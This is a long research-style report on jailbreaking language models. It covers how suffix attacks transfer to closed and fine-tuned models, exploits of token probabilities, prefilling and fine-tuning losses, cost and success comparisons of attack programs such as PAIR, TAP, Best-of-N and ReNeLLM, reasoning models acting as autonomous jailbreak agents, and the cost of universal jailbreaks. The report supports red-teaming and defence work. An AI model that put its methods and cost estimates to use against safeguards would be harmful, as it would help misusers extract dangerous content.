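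On every model, similarity of meaning between two requests explained under 5% of the variation in whether a suffix found for one worked on the other. A suffix found for one question about lemonade may therefore fail on another question about lemonade and work on something unrelated. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others. The measurements that do help predict success all require access to a model's internals, so a user can take them on the open model but not on the closed one.

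Ball and colleagues also saw the asymmetry in Du and colleagues' table, where suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2. The asymmetry was much larger in a public competition for prompt injection, a different kind of attack. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

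Attacks carry over most easily from well-defended models to weak ones, but someone working from free models needs them to work in the other direction. Finding an attack on a well-defended closed model first would require the access that transfer is meant to replace. A well-defended open model such as Llama 3 is a better starting point than a weak one, but GCG fails on it more often, so each usable suffix takes more computing power to find.

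### Fine-tuned and merged models

Attacks transfer much more reliably when the closed model was built from a public one. Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on their own data), then sell access to the result and keep the new weights private. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether the new model keeps the original's weaknesses. They fine-tuned each of eight public models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests when asked plainly.

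The researchers then ran GCG on each public parent for 100 harmful requests and tried the suffixes on its descendants, using HarmBench's classifier to judge success. Between 9.4% and 39.6% of the suffixes worked on both parent and descendant, roughly a third to a half of the rate GCG achieved with direct access to the fine-tuned weights. Knowing the exact parent mattered, as suffixes from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B worked on 40.2% of requests to descendants of Llama-2-7B but only 0.6% of requests to descendants of the larger Llama-2-13B.

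Tan and colleagues' own attack did far better, at 62.6–89.0%. It works in four stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the public parent on other tasks.
2. They test which suffixes that beat the parent also beat the copies.
3. They train simple classifiers to recognise the successful suffixes from the parent's internal activity. For Llama-2-7B, these predicted transfer to an unseen descendant with about 75% accuracy.
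4. They search for new suffixes that beat the parent and also resemble the ones that transferred.

The attacker never queries the real target during this process, so its provider has no queries to detect. But the preparation takes more work than plain GCG. Each 7-billion-parameter copy took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and the attack used four copies. That is 24 GPU-hours before the search begins, or about $48 at the same illustrative $2 an hour. Skill is a bigger obstacle than money, since the user has to fine-tune models and train classifiers on their internals.

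The inherited weakness remained after most changes a company might make to the model. Further training on human preferences lowered the attack's success rate to 54–76%, and compressing the weights made little difference. The rate was 52–64% on two 70-billion-parameter models, although the researchers fine-tuned these with a light method that leaves the original weights frozen.

Merging has a similar effect. Without further training, developers can combine several fine-tuned versions of a public model by adding together the changes each made to the parent's weights. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched for suffixes that would work on any such combination. Their program alternates between improving the suffix and adjusting the mixture to resist it as much as possible. The resulting suffixes succeeded 61.3–89.1% of the time on unseen mixtures from six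 public models, compared with 11.0–23.5% for plain GCG. The attacker doesn't need to know which versions went into the mixture or which merging method the developer used, but does need to know the parent, because suffixes built for one parent transferred much less well to mixtures based on another.

Both teams built the models they attacked, so their results apply most directly to products made in the same way, such as a customer-service bot fine-tuned from Llama. Replit, a coding platform, built a code-repair model on a public DeepSeek model in 2024, though such a model would be poorly suited to most kinds of misuse. Some companies don't disclose which model they started from, so outsiders have to guess.

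The results do not cover Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, because their developers have never released the models they were trained from. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss is related to GPT-5, so practising on it may help attackers, but GPT-5 was not trained from it. Some services, however, sell access to an unmodified open-weight model. A user can then search for an attack on an identical private copy, as Bishop Fox did with Broken Hill, and the service differs from that copy only in the standing instructions and filters it adds.

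The exception therefore covers many smaller products but almost none of the strongest closed models. It has limited appeal to misusers, because anyone who knows the public parent can usually download it and remove its refusals instead of transferring an attack. Attacking the descendant makes sense mainly if it has knowledge, data or tools that the parent lacks, or if the user has no suitable hardware and got the suffix from someone else.

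### Why token probabilities help a search

A user who searches directly on a closed service needs to know whether one failed attempt was better than another. Suppose one suffix gives the lemonade chatbot a 0.1% chance of starting its reply with "Sure", and a small change raises that to 0.2%. The chatbot still refuses almost every time. A user who sees only the text would need more than 10,000 replies to each version to tell them apart reliably. If the service always returns its likeliest reply, the user would see the same refusal every time and learn nothing. If the service also reports token probabilities, one reply to each version is enough to show the difference.

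Random search needs only the probability of "Sure" as feedback. It changes a few tokens, keeps the change if that probability goes up, and tries again. The search in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* calculates a loss but no gradients, and it succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 43.9% for GCG.

APIs usually list the probabilities of only a few of the most likely tokens. If "Sure" is not among them, the program still can't measure whether a change to the prompt helped. A handwritten prompt that already brings the model close to complying can put "Sure" on the list, and the random search can then work to raise its probability.

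Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combined the two in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). Using 50 harmful requests and GPT-4 as judge, they reported 100% success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both of which returned token probabilities through OpenAI's API. Du and colleagues later ran the method on three open models without defences, and it succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, 85% to Llama-3-8B and 77% to Vicuna-13B. GCG succeeded on only 28% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. The search was simple, but the handwritten part took people who understood the models, and they sometimes had to adapt it to the target. Others could copy their work once it was published.

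### What APIs have exposed

Andriushchenko and colleagues could not use token probabilities on Anthropic's Claude models because the API did not return them. But the API did let developers write the first words of Claude's answer, a feature called prefilling that developers used to control the format of replies. GCG takes an hour to search for a suffix that makes a model begin with "Sure, here is how to make lemonade", whereas a user with prefilling could type those words directly. The researchers reported 100% success on the Claude models of the time through either prefilling or transfer.

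Fine-tuning services can reveal similar information. A customer uploads example questions with the desired answers, and the service reports a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted those answers. GCG tries to minimise the same quantity. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use the losses from Google's fine-tuning service to guide a search for prompt injections against Gemini models, with success rates of 65–82%. The search was cheap because Google did not charge for the training jobs, but it had to run through a service that Google could monitor.

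Providers have already closed some of these openings on particular models. OpenAI's chat API offered the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position in 2024, but its first reasoning models, released that September, did not support the feature. Anthropic ended prefilling for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An attack that depends on a field missing from the API's reply will fail even if its code works. Such details vary between models from the same company and can change with any release, so anyone judging whether a published attack would still run in December 2026 needs to check the current documentation for that exact model.

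### How much the provider can control

A provider can remove token probabilities, prefilling and fine-tuning losses from its API without retraining the model, and users cannot restore them, however much skill or computing power they have. Removing token probabilities also hurts legitimate developers, who use them to measure how confident a model is in its answer. A provider could reduce this harm by keeping the features for customers it has checked, or for weaker models whose answers would be little help to someone seeking to misuse them.

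Removing these features does not stop attacks that need only text, but it forces the user to switch to another kind of program, often one that uses a paid helper model to rewrite prompts. A search that gets less information from each call also tends to need more calls, which gives the provider more chances to notice the attack.

Companies have less control over transferred attacks. They cannot prevent others from releasing open-weight models or from searching for attacks on them in private. A single transferred prompt also gives a company's account monitors little evidence, because the thousands of failed attempts happened on someone else's computer. The company can still decide how its service handles the prompt.

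Tests by Du and colleagues give a rough idea of how much safety classifiers reduce an attack's success. They ran five attacks based on suffixes or similar searches on three open models, and the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. WildGuard, a freely available classifier, reduced that to 1% or less, whether it screened requests or answers. Llama Guard, another free classifier, reduced it only to about 25%. None of the attacks was designed to get past both a model and a classifier, so a determined expert would probably do better, but a beginner with a downloaded suffix would not know how to adapt it. WildGuard needed about 29 GB of memory and added more than two seconds per request, which a large provider can handle more easily than a small one.

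Companies that build on public models can also make attacks developed on the public model less effective against their own version. Du and colleagues trained a 16 MB add-on that steers the search for jailbreak suffixes towards useless ones or ones containing recognisable tokens. Suffixes found on the original model had no success on the modified one, although the team did not count any jailbreak that the defender could trace as a success. Tan and colleagues instead rearranged the public model's weights in a secret way that leaves its answers unchanged, then fine-tuned the result. On four model families, this cut their attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. Six existing defences reduced it much less, but none of them was a classifier that checks the model's answers, which is the obvious first defence for such a company to add.

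## Attack programs that only send prompts: eleven methods on equal budgets

Programs that need only the text of a model's replies work even when the provider hides token probabilities. The target model runs on the provider's hardware, so the user's computer can be an ordinary laptop.

These programs write their prompts in three main ways:

- Fixed templates. Researchers write a few disguises in advance, such as a fictional scene or a programming exercise, and the program inserts the harmful request into each one. The user needs only an API key for the target.
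- Repeated random variation. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of the request, then sends version after version until one gets an answer. This also takes only an API key, but many more calls.
- Rewriting by a helper model. PAIR has a second language model write a jailbreak, shows it the target's reply and asks for an improved version. TAP does the same along several branches at once and drops the weaker ones. The user needs access to the helper as well, and the helper has to be willing to write jailbreaks.

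All of these programs also need a judge, which can be the user or another model. Small open-weight models can serve as helper and judge. Hosting companies run these models and charge by the token, so a user who rents every model needs no GPU.

### Fair-ASR

To compare attack programs fairly, He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, retested eleven of them with the same maximum number of target calls per request. They counted calls because outsiders can observe them. Boreiko and colleagues instead counted arithmetic operations, which outsiders can only guess for a closed model. Providers also ration and monitor target calls.

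Write $B$ for the budget of target calls per request and $n$ for the number of requests. Let $s_i(B)$ be 1 if the judge accepts at least one of the first $B$ replies to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B)$$

The program stops at its first success. Refusals, blocked replies and warm-up calls all count toward the budget. A second measure, average target calls, is the mean number of calls per request, counting a request that never succeeds as the full $B$. Suppose the budget is 100 calls per request and the program tries four requests. Three succeed, on calls 2, 10 and 28, and the fourth never does. ASR@100 is 75%, and the average is 35 calls.

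The main test used 200 HarmBench requests and five target models: two Llama 3.1 models, the two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, the only closed model. The helper was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. Programs that could keep generating new prompts had a budget of 100 calls per request, while the template attacks stopped when they ran out of templates.

| Attack | Source of prompts | Success, average of five models | Average target calls | Success on GPT-4o |
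|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Helper model | 98.7% | 3.9 | 98.5% |
| CodeAttack | Eight templates | 90.7% | 8 at most | 89.0% |
| CipherChat | Five templates | 88.5% | 5 at most | 96.0% |
| Best-of-N | Random variation | 81.3% | 42.5 | 54.5% |
| TAP | Helper model | 70.3% | 40.3 | 85.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Helper model | 65.9% | 48.8 | 63.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Helper model | 61.7% | 51.2 | 72.5% |
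| PAIR | Helper model | 60.8% | 47.8 | 78.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | Helper model | 43.7% | 62.4 | 15.0% |
| AutoDAN | Helper model | 27.7% | 80.4 | 29.5% |
| DeepInception | Eight templates | 24.1% | 8 at most | 34.0% |

CodeAttack's eight templates did better than six of the seven programs that use a helper model, each of which could make up to 100 calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single template got answers to 62% of requests with one call per request. A person could copy such a template from the repository and paste in the request by hand. For these five models, much of the danger in the published code therefore comes from material that people can use without programming.

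The ranking also depends on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) but a lower one after a hundred (91.5% to 96.0%). The helper's rewrites work better than random changes at first, but random changes continue to produce new successes for longer.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B. A rewriting attack with up to 25 replies beat a single try of DeepInception by 64% to 32%. When both had at most five replies, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The five-reply limit came with a cut in the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

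### Calls to the helper model

ReNeLLM's count in the table is very low, at about four calls per request, but it includes only calls to the target. Before the program sends a prompt, its helper rewrites the request and a filter checks that the harmful meaning has survived. If the rewrite fails the check, the helper tries again, up to ten times.

He and colleagues therefore counted the helper's calls ("attacker calls") separately in a test on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 requests from JailbreakBench. ReNeLLM reached 60% success with one target call per request but averaged 17.5 attacker calls. For the same success rate, PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but averaged only 7.1 attacker calls, including requests on which it succeeded early. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed a budget of four target calls and averaged 30 attacker calls, whereas TAP needed a budget of 89 target calls and averaged 59 attacker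 calls. These counts exclude calls to ReNeLLM's filter and the judge.

The target's provider sees every target call, but the attacker calls go to another company or to the user's own machine. A program that makes few target calls and many attacker calls therefore gives the target's provider less to notice, even if it costs more in total.

Success also depends on the choice of helper. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran four programs against Qwen2.5-7B with ten target calls per request, first with Mixtral-8x7B as the helper and then with the older Vicuna-13B. TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%, while that of their own newer program fell only from 86% to 78%. A beginner who uses whatever model is free may get far less than the published rate without knowing why.

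### Easy and hard requests

It is tempting to read a success rate as a chance per try that the user can simply repeat. If every try on every request had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the result after $B$ tries would be

$$\text{ASR@}B = 1-(1-p)^B$$

If each call had the same independent chance $p$ of success, Best-of-N's 43.5% success rate after five calls on Llama-3.1-8B would mean $(1-p)^5 = 0.565$, so $p$ is about 0.11. At that rate, only about one request in 90,000 should still be unsuccessful after 100 calls, but 8 of 200 were in the experiment. A constant $p$ of 0.11 also predicts an average of about nine calls per request, but the program used 27.4.

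Some requests are harder than others. If half of them had a 25% chance of success per try and the other half 2.5%, the formula, applied to each half separately and averaged, would give 44% after five tries and 96% after a hundred, very close to what Best-of-N achieved. Real requests surely vary more smoothly, but the example shows how the easy ones account for most of the early successes.

The gap was even larger in a separate test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ran Best-of-N on the same model, with 100 tries at each of 100 HarmBench requests. Overall, 11.3% of tries succeeded, almost exactly the $p$ in the calculation above, yet for 11 of the requests all 100 tries failed.

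*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fitted a statistical model of this variation to five open-weight language models. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest spread in difficulty. A request one standard deviation harder than average had about 15% of the average request's chance of success on each try. Most of the experiments added random noise inside the model rather than to the spelling, but a test with altered characters showed the same structure. Curves fitted to data from up to 100 tries predicted success at 10,000 tries.

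A misuser usually has one request in mind, so the difficulty of that request matters more than the average. If each try has a 25% chance of success, a few tries will usually be enough, but if the chance is one in a thousand, a hundred tries will all fail about nine times in ten.

### The price of one request

He and colleagues allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens, or 3,072 from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. At assumed prices of $2 per million tokens the target reads and $10 per million it writes, a call with a 500-token prompt and a reply of the maximum length costs about 1.1 cents, or 3.2 cents for a reasoning model. The assumed prices are round numbers, not any provider's list price.

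- Best-of-N averaged 64 calls per request on GPT-4o, which comes to 72 cents. Since it succeeded on 54.5% of requests, that is about $1.30 per success.
- ReNeLLM's route to 90% on Llama-3.1-8B takes at most four target calls and about 30 attacker calls. Even if the helper cost as much as the target, a request would cost less than 40 cents.
- A full budget of 100 calls to a reasoning model costs $3.17.

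A judge that reads 1,500 tokens per reply would add 0.3 cents a try at the same price. Refusals are much shorter than the limit, so actual costs would often be lower. If prices were ten times as high, one answer would still usually cost less than $15. Money is therefore a weak barrier to getting one answer out of these models, though a universal jailbreak costs much more.

Like GCG's original code, these programs can fail without an error message. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own attacks had sent the same prompt a hundred times to a model set to give its most likely reply, so this amounted to a single try, though every stored reply looked normal. They also warn that when a judge's API fails, for instance because the user has run out of credit, HarmBench's scoring program records the reply as safe.

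### Results on newer closed models

The high success rates in the main Fair-ASR test do not carry over to newer closed services. In a second test, He and colleagues tried 100 JailbreakBench requests on three of these services, with 20 target calls per request. GPT-4o judged the responses, and only its top score counted as a success. The team also added its own attack, ReCode, which combines one rewrite by a helper with random changes and a programming-style template.

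| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (eight templates) | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

CodeAttack's success rate fell from 89% on GPT-4o to 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on the other two models, although the requests and judge also differed. A drop is to be expected, since companies have had two years to study its templates. None of the older programs did well on all three models. ReCode was far more effective on GPT-5, where it averaged 7.2 calls to the target model and as many to the attacker model. At the assumed prices, its target calls cost 23 cents per request, or 27 cents per success.

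ReCode is new, and He and colleagues published its code. It shows that new combinations of old tricks can restore much of the success that the individual tricks have lost. The older figures show how quickly a downloaded program can lose effectiveness. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReCode made 1,580 calls for the 100 requests, and the service marked 40% of them as filtered. A simpler variant did somewhat better, at 57%.

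Tan and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a more recent but smaller model. In their program, an evaluation model grades each reply on several points, such as how specific it is, and the program uses the grades to choose how the helper should rewrite the prompt. It succeeded on 14% of 100 requests within five calls, 19% within ten and 31% within forty. PAIR succeeded on 2% within ten calls, and TAP on 25% within forty. Within ten calls, the new program succeeded on 66% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% to GPT-4.1 mini. All three targets are lightweight models, so the results may not hold for their makers' flagship models.

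Claude models also resisted best when researchers replayed attacks developed on other models. *ContextualJailbreak* replayed 40 invented conversations that it had found by attacking gpt-oss-120B. They worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. While searching for such conversations, the program got a nearly complete answer from gpt-oss-120B on 40% of requests within ten tries, and it needed 100 tries to reach 90%.

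A separate classifier can protect even a model that is easy to attack. Best-of-N got answers to 89 of the 100 requests that Zhang and colleagues put to an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, but only 16 when Llama Guard 3 screened the prompts. Tan and colleagues applied the same classifier to Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and their program's success rate fell from 86% to 28%. However, they filtered only the final answers, and a program with access to the filter's decisions during its search might have found a way around it. A filter for gibberish blocked none of these prompts, because they are ordinary prose.

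### Reasoning models as attackers

A capable reasoning model might make the helper's software unnecessary by planning the whole attack itself. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave this task to DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They gave each model a harmful goal and had it talk to a target for ten turns without human help. The study covered 70 goals and nine targets. They conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking inexpensive and open to non-experts.

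Their headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals. But a goal counted as a success if any attacker got the highest harm score from any target. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each goal had 360 chances. For someone who wants an answer from one particular model, that model's own figure is more relevant. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer on 90% of goals, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86% (two of the 70). The attackers varied almost as much, from 90% for DeepSeek-R1 to 13% for Qwen3, which often revealed its tactics or slipped out of the attacker role.

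The models ran the conversations alone, but Hagendorff and colleagues first wrote them a detailed system prompt and refined it through extensive pretesting. It explained the gradual approach, how to respond to refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. When an attacker got only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it did not seem able to do so. The attackers mostly used the forms of persuasion in the prompt. The team also drew up the 70 goals with Grok 3's help, checked them by hand and set up three judge models.

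So the method replaces programming skill with skill at writing instructions, which more people have but which is still needed, at least with these attackers from 2025. Hagendorff and colleagues withheld the system prompt, the goals and the conversations, so a reader of the paper would have to redo the pretesting.

The choice of attacker mattered as much as the instructions. With the same system prompt, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 got the highest harm score in only 4 of 900 replies. In another small test, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety reminder to every message the targets received, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 5 of its 900 prompts. A provider could add such a reminder cheaply, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it would disrupt.

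### What the judge counts as an answer

Nguyen and colleagues used several judges to score eight attacks on three small models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translated the replies back. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave it 96.0%, which ranked it first. A language model judging whether the answer was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%, which ranked it last. Among 50 of the replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

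Safety classifiers make poor judges for a different reason. They detect harmful content, so they may flag a reply that only repeats the harmful request. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the Best-of-N replies from Llama-3.1-8B with the classifier WildGuard, the success rate per try rose from 11.3% to 22.4%. In another of their tests, the same switch raised the share of requests with at least one success by 58 percentage points.

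These errors build up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, a program has about an 8% chance of a false success in eight tries and a 63% chance in 100. The main Fair-ASR test used a classifier as judge, so such errors probably inflate Best-of-N's 81.3% more than CodeAttack's 90.7%. On two models, He and colleagues also tested CodeAttack's templates with their stricter GPT-4o judge. Its success rate fell only from 89% to 86% on gpt-oss-20B and from 82% to 76% on gpt-oss-120B, which suggests that most of its successes there were real.

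A comparison can be unfair even if it uses the same judge throughout, since the judge may make different mistakes on different models. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a judge's errors raise the success rate measured on one model to 60% and lower it on another to 46%. Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that changing an answer's presentation but not its content fooled every general-purpose language model tested as a judge.

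A lenient judge inflates the success rate and can also leave the person running the program with a useless reply, because the search stops at the first reply the judge accepts. Even a reply correctly judged harmful may be of little use. Zhang and colleagues graded one attack's successes on Llama-3.1-8B, which was checking its own inputs for harm in that test. The attack had obtained harmful answers to 67 of 100 requests, but only 24 of those answers included specifics that someone could act on.

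### Requests that a model may answer anyway

Many test requests are also milder than the word "harmful" suggests. One in AdvBench, a widely used set, asks for a letter that makes false accusations about someone to their employer. Such a letter would be nasty, but few people need a jailbreak to write one. Hagendorff and colleagues rejected AdvBench for their study after finding that many of its requests were redundant or nonsensical, including some for videos, which a text model can't make.

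Some models answer harmful requests without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Vicuna-7B, and their stricter judge counted 24% of the first replies as successes. Llama-2-7B answered none the first time. When the team sent it each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, the same judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while an informal check by hand found about 42%.

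A fair test of a program that makes 100 tries would compare it with 100 plain requests. He and colleagues did not include this comparison among their eleven attacks, so part of Best-of-N's success on weaker models may come from repetition alone. Hagendorff and colleagues did test plain requests, though only once each, and even the most compliant target gave top-scoring answers to only 4% of them. Most of their attackers' success must therefore come from the conversations. Tan and colleagues used AdvBench for Claude Haiku 5.5, so some of the 31% may be answers that someone could have written without help.

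## The price of a reusable jailbreak, with and without an expert

Getting one answer may cost only a few dollars, but a universal jailbreak takes a longer search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of that search for the flagship models of four companies. They ran the tests for FAR.AI in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

### How the test worked

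The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Each of 23 core blocks can carry a harmful request by itself, and the other 44 strengthen it, disguise it or follow it up. Most of the ideas came from papers, code repositories and online communities, but the team usually rewrote them so that they would work with any request. A candidate jailbreak consists of one core block and a selection of the others. The blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and the team tested 1,500:

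- A program picked 1,000 at random, without regard to which blocks tend to work.
- One experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems in order to test them, put together the other 500.

Both sets cover the 23 core blocks about evenly. Unlike the prompts of PAIR and TAP, the candidates do not adapt to the target's replies. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave stresses in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

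The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical details, and outside specialists reviewed those. The other half state a harmful aim openly. Each candidate then went through up to three rounds in each domain:

1. It faced 8 requests and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. It faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
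3. It faced all 72 and had to succeed on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

A candidate that passed the third round in any one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. The first round took 240,000 prompts across the four models, so the team used the full set of requests only on the few candidates that passed the earlier rounds. An answer passed only if GPT-5.4 mini graded it as helpful, as addressing the request, and as covering enough of a checklist of harmful details.

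### Results for four models

| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Average spend per jailbreak | Found in the expert's set (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | $58 | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | $278 | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | 0 |

The average spend per jailbreak is the cost of the whole random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total cost of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

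The two models that held up, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not have an advantage in reasoning settings. They ran the first round at a medium setting, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest settings throughout, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's newer model was not clearly safer than its older one. The expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in biology and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

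Repeating the requests explains very little of this. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Biology is also the domain where every service blocked at least 80% of plain requests before the model had written anything. Gemini's service blocked no plain requests this way about cyberattacks, explosives, or radiological and nuclear weapons, and random search found universal jailbreaks in all three domains. This suggests that a filter separate from the model provides much of the protection, but the pattern has exceptions. Grok's service blocked 39% of plain chemical requests and still had universal jailbreaks there. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked under 3% of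 plain chemical requests and had no universal jailbreaks there, so it must have had other defences that worked.

The results do not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. Neither search found a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. A jailbreak counted if it reached 75% in at least one domain, and most of those found by random search did so in just one.

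### What the expert added

Someone trying the random candidates one by one on Grok 4.5 would need about 16 tries, on average, to find a universal jailbreak. With the expert's candidates, they would need 1.3. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages are 56 and 2.2. The expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains much more often than the random ones.

Skill raised the yield by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini, but it made less difference to what an attacker could achieve. Random search already found universal jailbreaks at an average cost of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so expertise mainly saved money that most people could find anyway. Expertise added nothing on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where an attacker would have needed the help.

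The expert and the random search found the same kind of weakness. Timm and colleagues compared average success rates across the ten pairings of a domain with Grok or Gemini, and the pairings fell in almost the same order for both sets of candidates (a correlation of 0.93). The expert did better by repeatedly using a small group of effective blocks and leaving out those that had no effect or lowered the success rate. A list of good blocks would be easy to pass on, and somebody with the results of the random search could probably work out much of it by checking which blocks raised the success rate.

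However, this was a single red-teamer who had to give every core block an equal share, including the poor ones, and did not tailor the set to any one model. A specialist who is free to study a service's replies and revise the attack has a much better chance against the strong models, but FAR.AI did not measure how many hours that would take.

The random search also didn't test what a person without skill could do, because the program chose from blocks that FAR.AI's researchers had collected, rewritten and tested. A beginner does not start with such a collection. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an idea of how people do without one. In its public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and only 1,179 of them (26%) got a model to break its rules. Some of the rest may have barely tried, but the contest had prizes and presumably attracted people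 who thought they were good at jailbreaking.

### The cost of finding the first one

An attacker needs one universal jailbreak, not 63, and the average spend is a poor guide to the price of the first. Timm and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for an attacker who takes candidates in random order and stops at the first that proves reliable. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times D$$

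Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt. The term in square brackets is the average number of tests per candidate, which depends on how the attacker screens them. $N$ is the number of candidates in the pool and $W$ is the number expected to pass every test, so the attacker has to try roughly $N/W$ candidates. $D$ corrects for near-duplicates.

Most of the work lies in making sure that a candidate is reliable. A jailbreak that succeeds on three requests out of four may have been lucky. To tell one that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the better one, the attacker needs $K = 103$ tests. Giving every candidate 103 tests would be wasteful, since most are useless. The attacker in the estimate first runs $K_1 = 8$ tests, drops any candidate that succeeds on fewer than four, and completes the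 103 only for the rest. If a share $\bar{s}$ of 10% survive the screen, the average is

$$8 + 0.1 \times (103 - 8) = 17.5$$

tests per candidate, about a sixth of the original number.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
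| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Screening makes the first universal jailbreak roughly five to eleven times cheaper to find in the domains that have one. A single screening test gives most of that saving. If the attacker tries each candidate on one request and drops it when that fails, the median cost for Grok over the five domains falls from $925 to $129. An impatient attacker would do this anyway, without knowing any statistics.

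The correction for near-duplicates is harder to justify. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the share of their distinguishing parts that both contain. If two jailbreaks have three such parts each and share one, they have five different parts between them and an overlap of 1/5. If every pair among ten equally good jailbreaks overlaps that much, the formula counts the ten as about 3.6 distinct ones. $D$ is then 10/3.6, or 2.8, so the estimated cost nearly triples.

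The correction assumes that ten variants of one idea are a single weakness, which an attacker could easily miss. That makes sense for an attacker who has a different collection of blocks and may not have the idea at all. But an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool reaches a first success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other, so for that attacker the correction makes the estimate too high.

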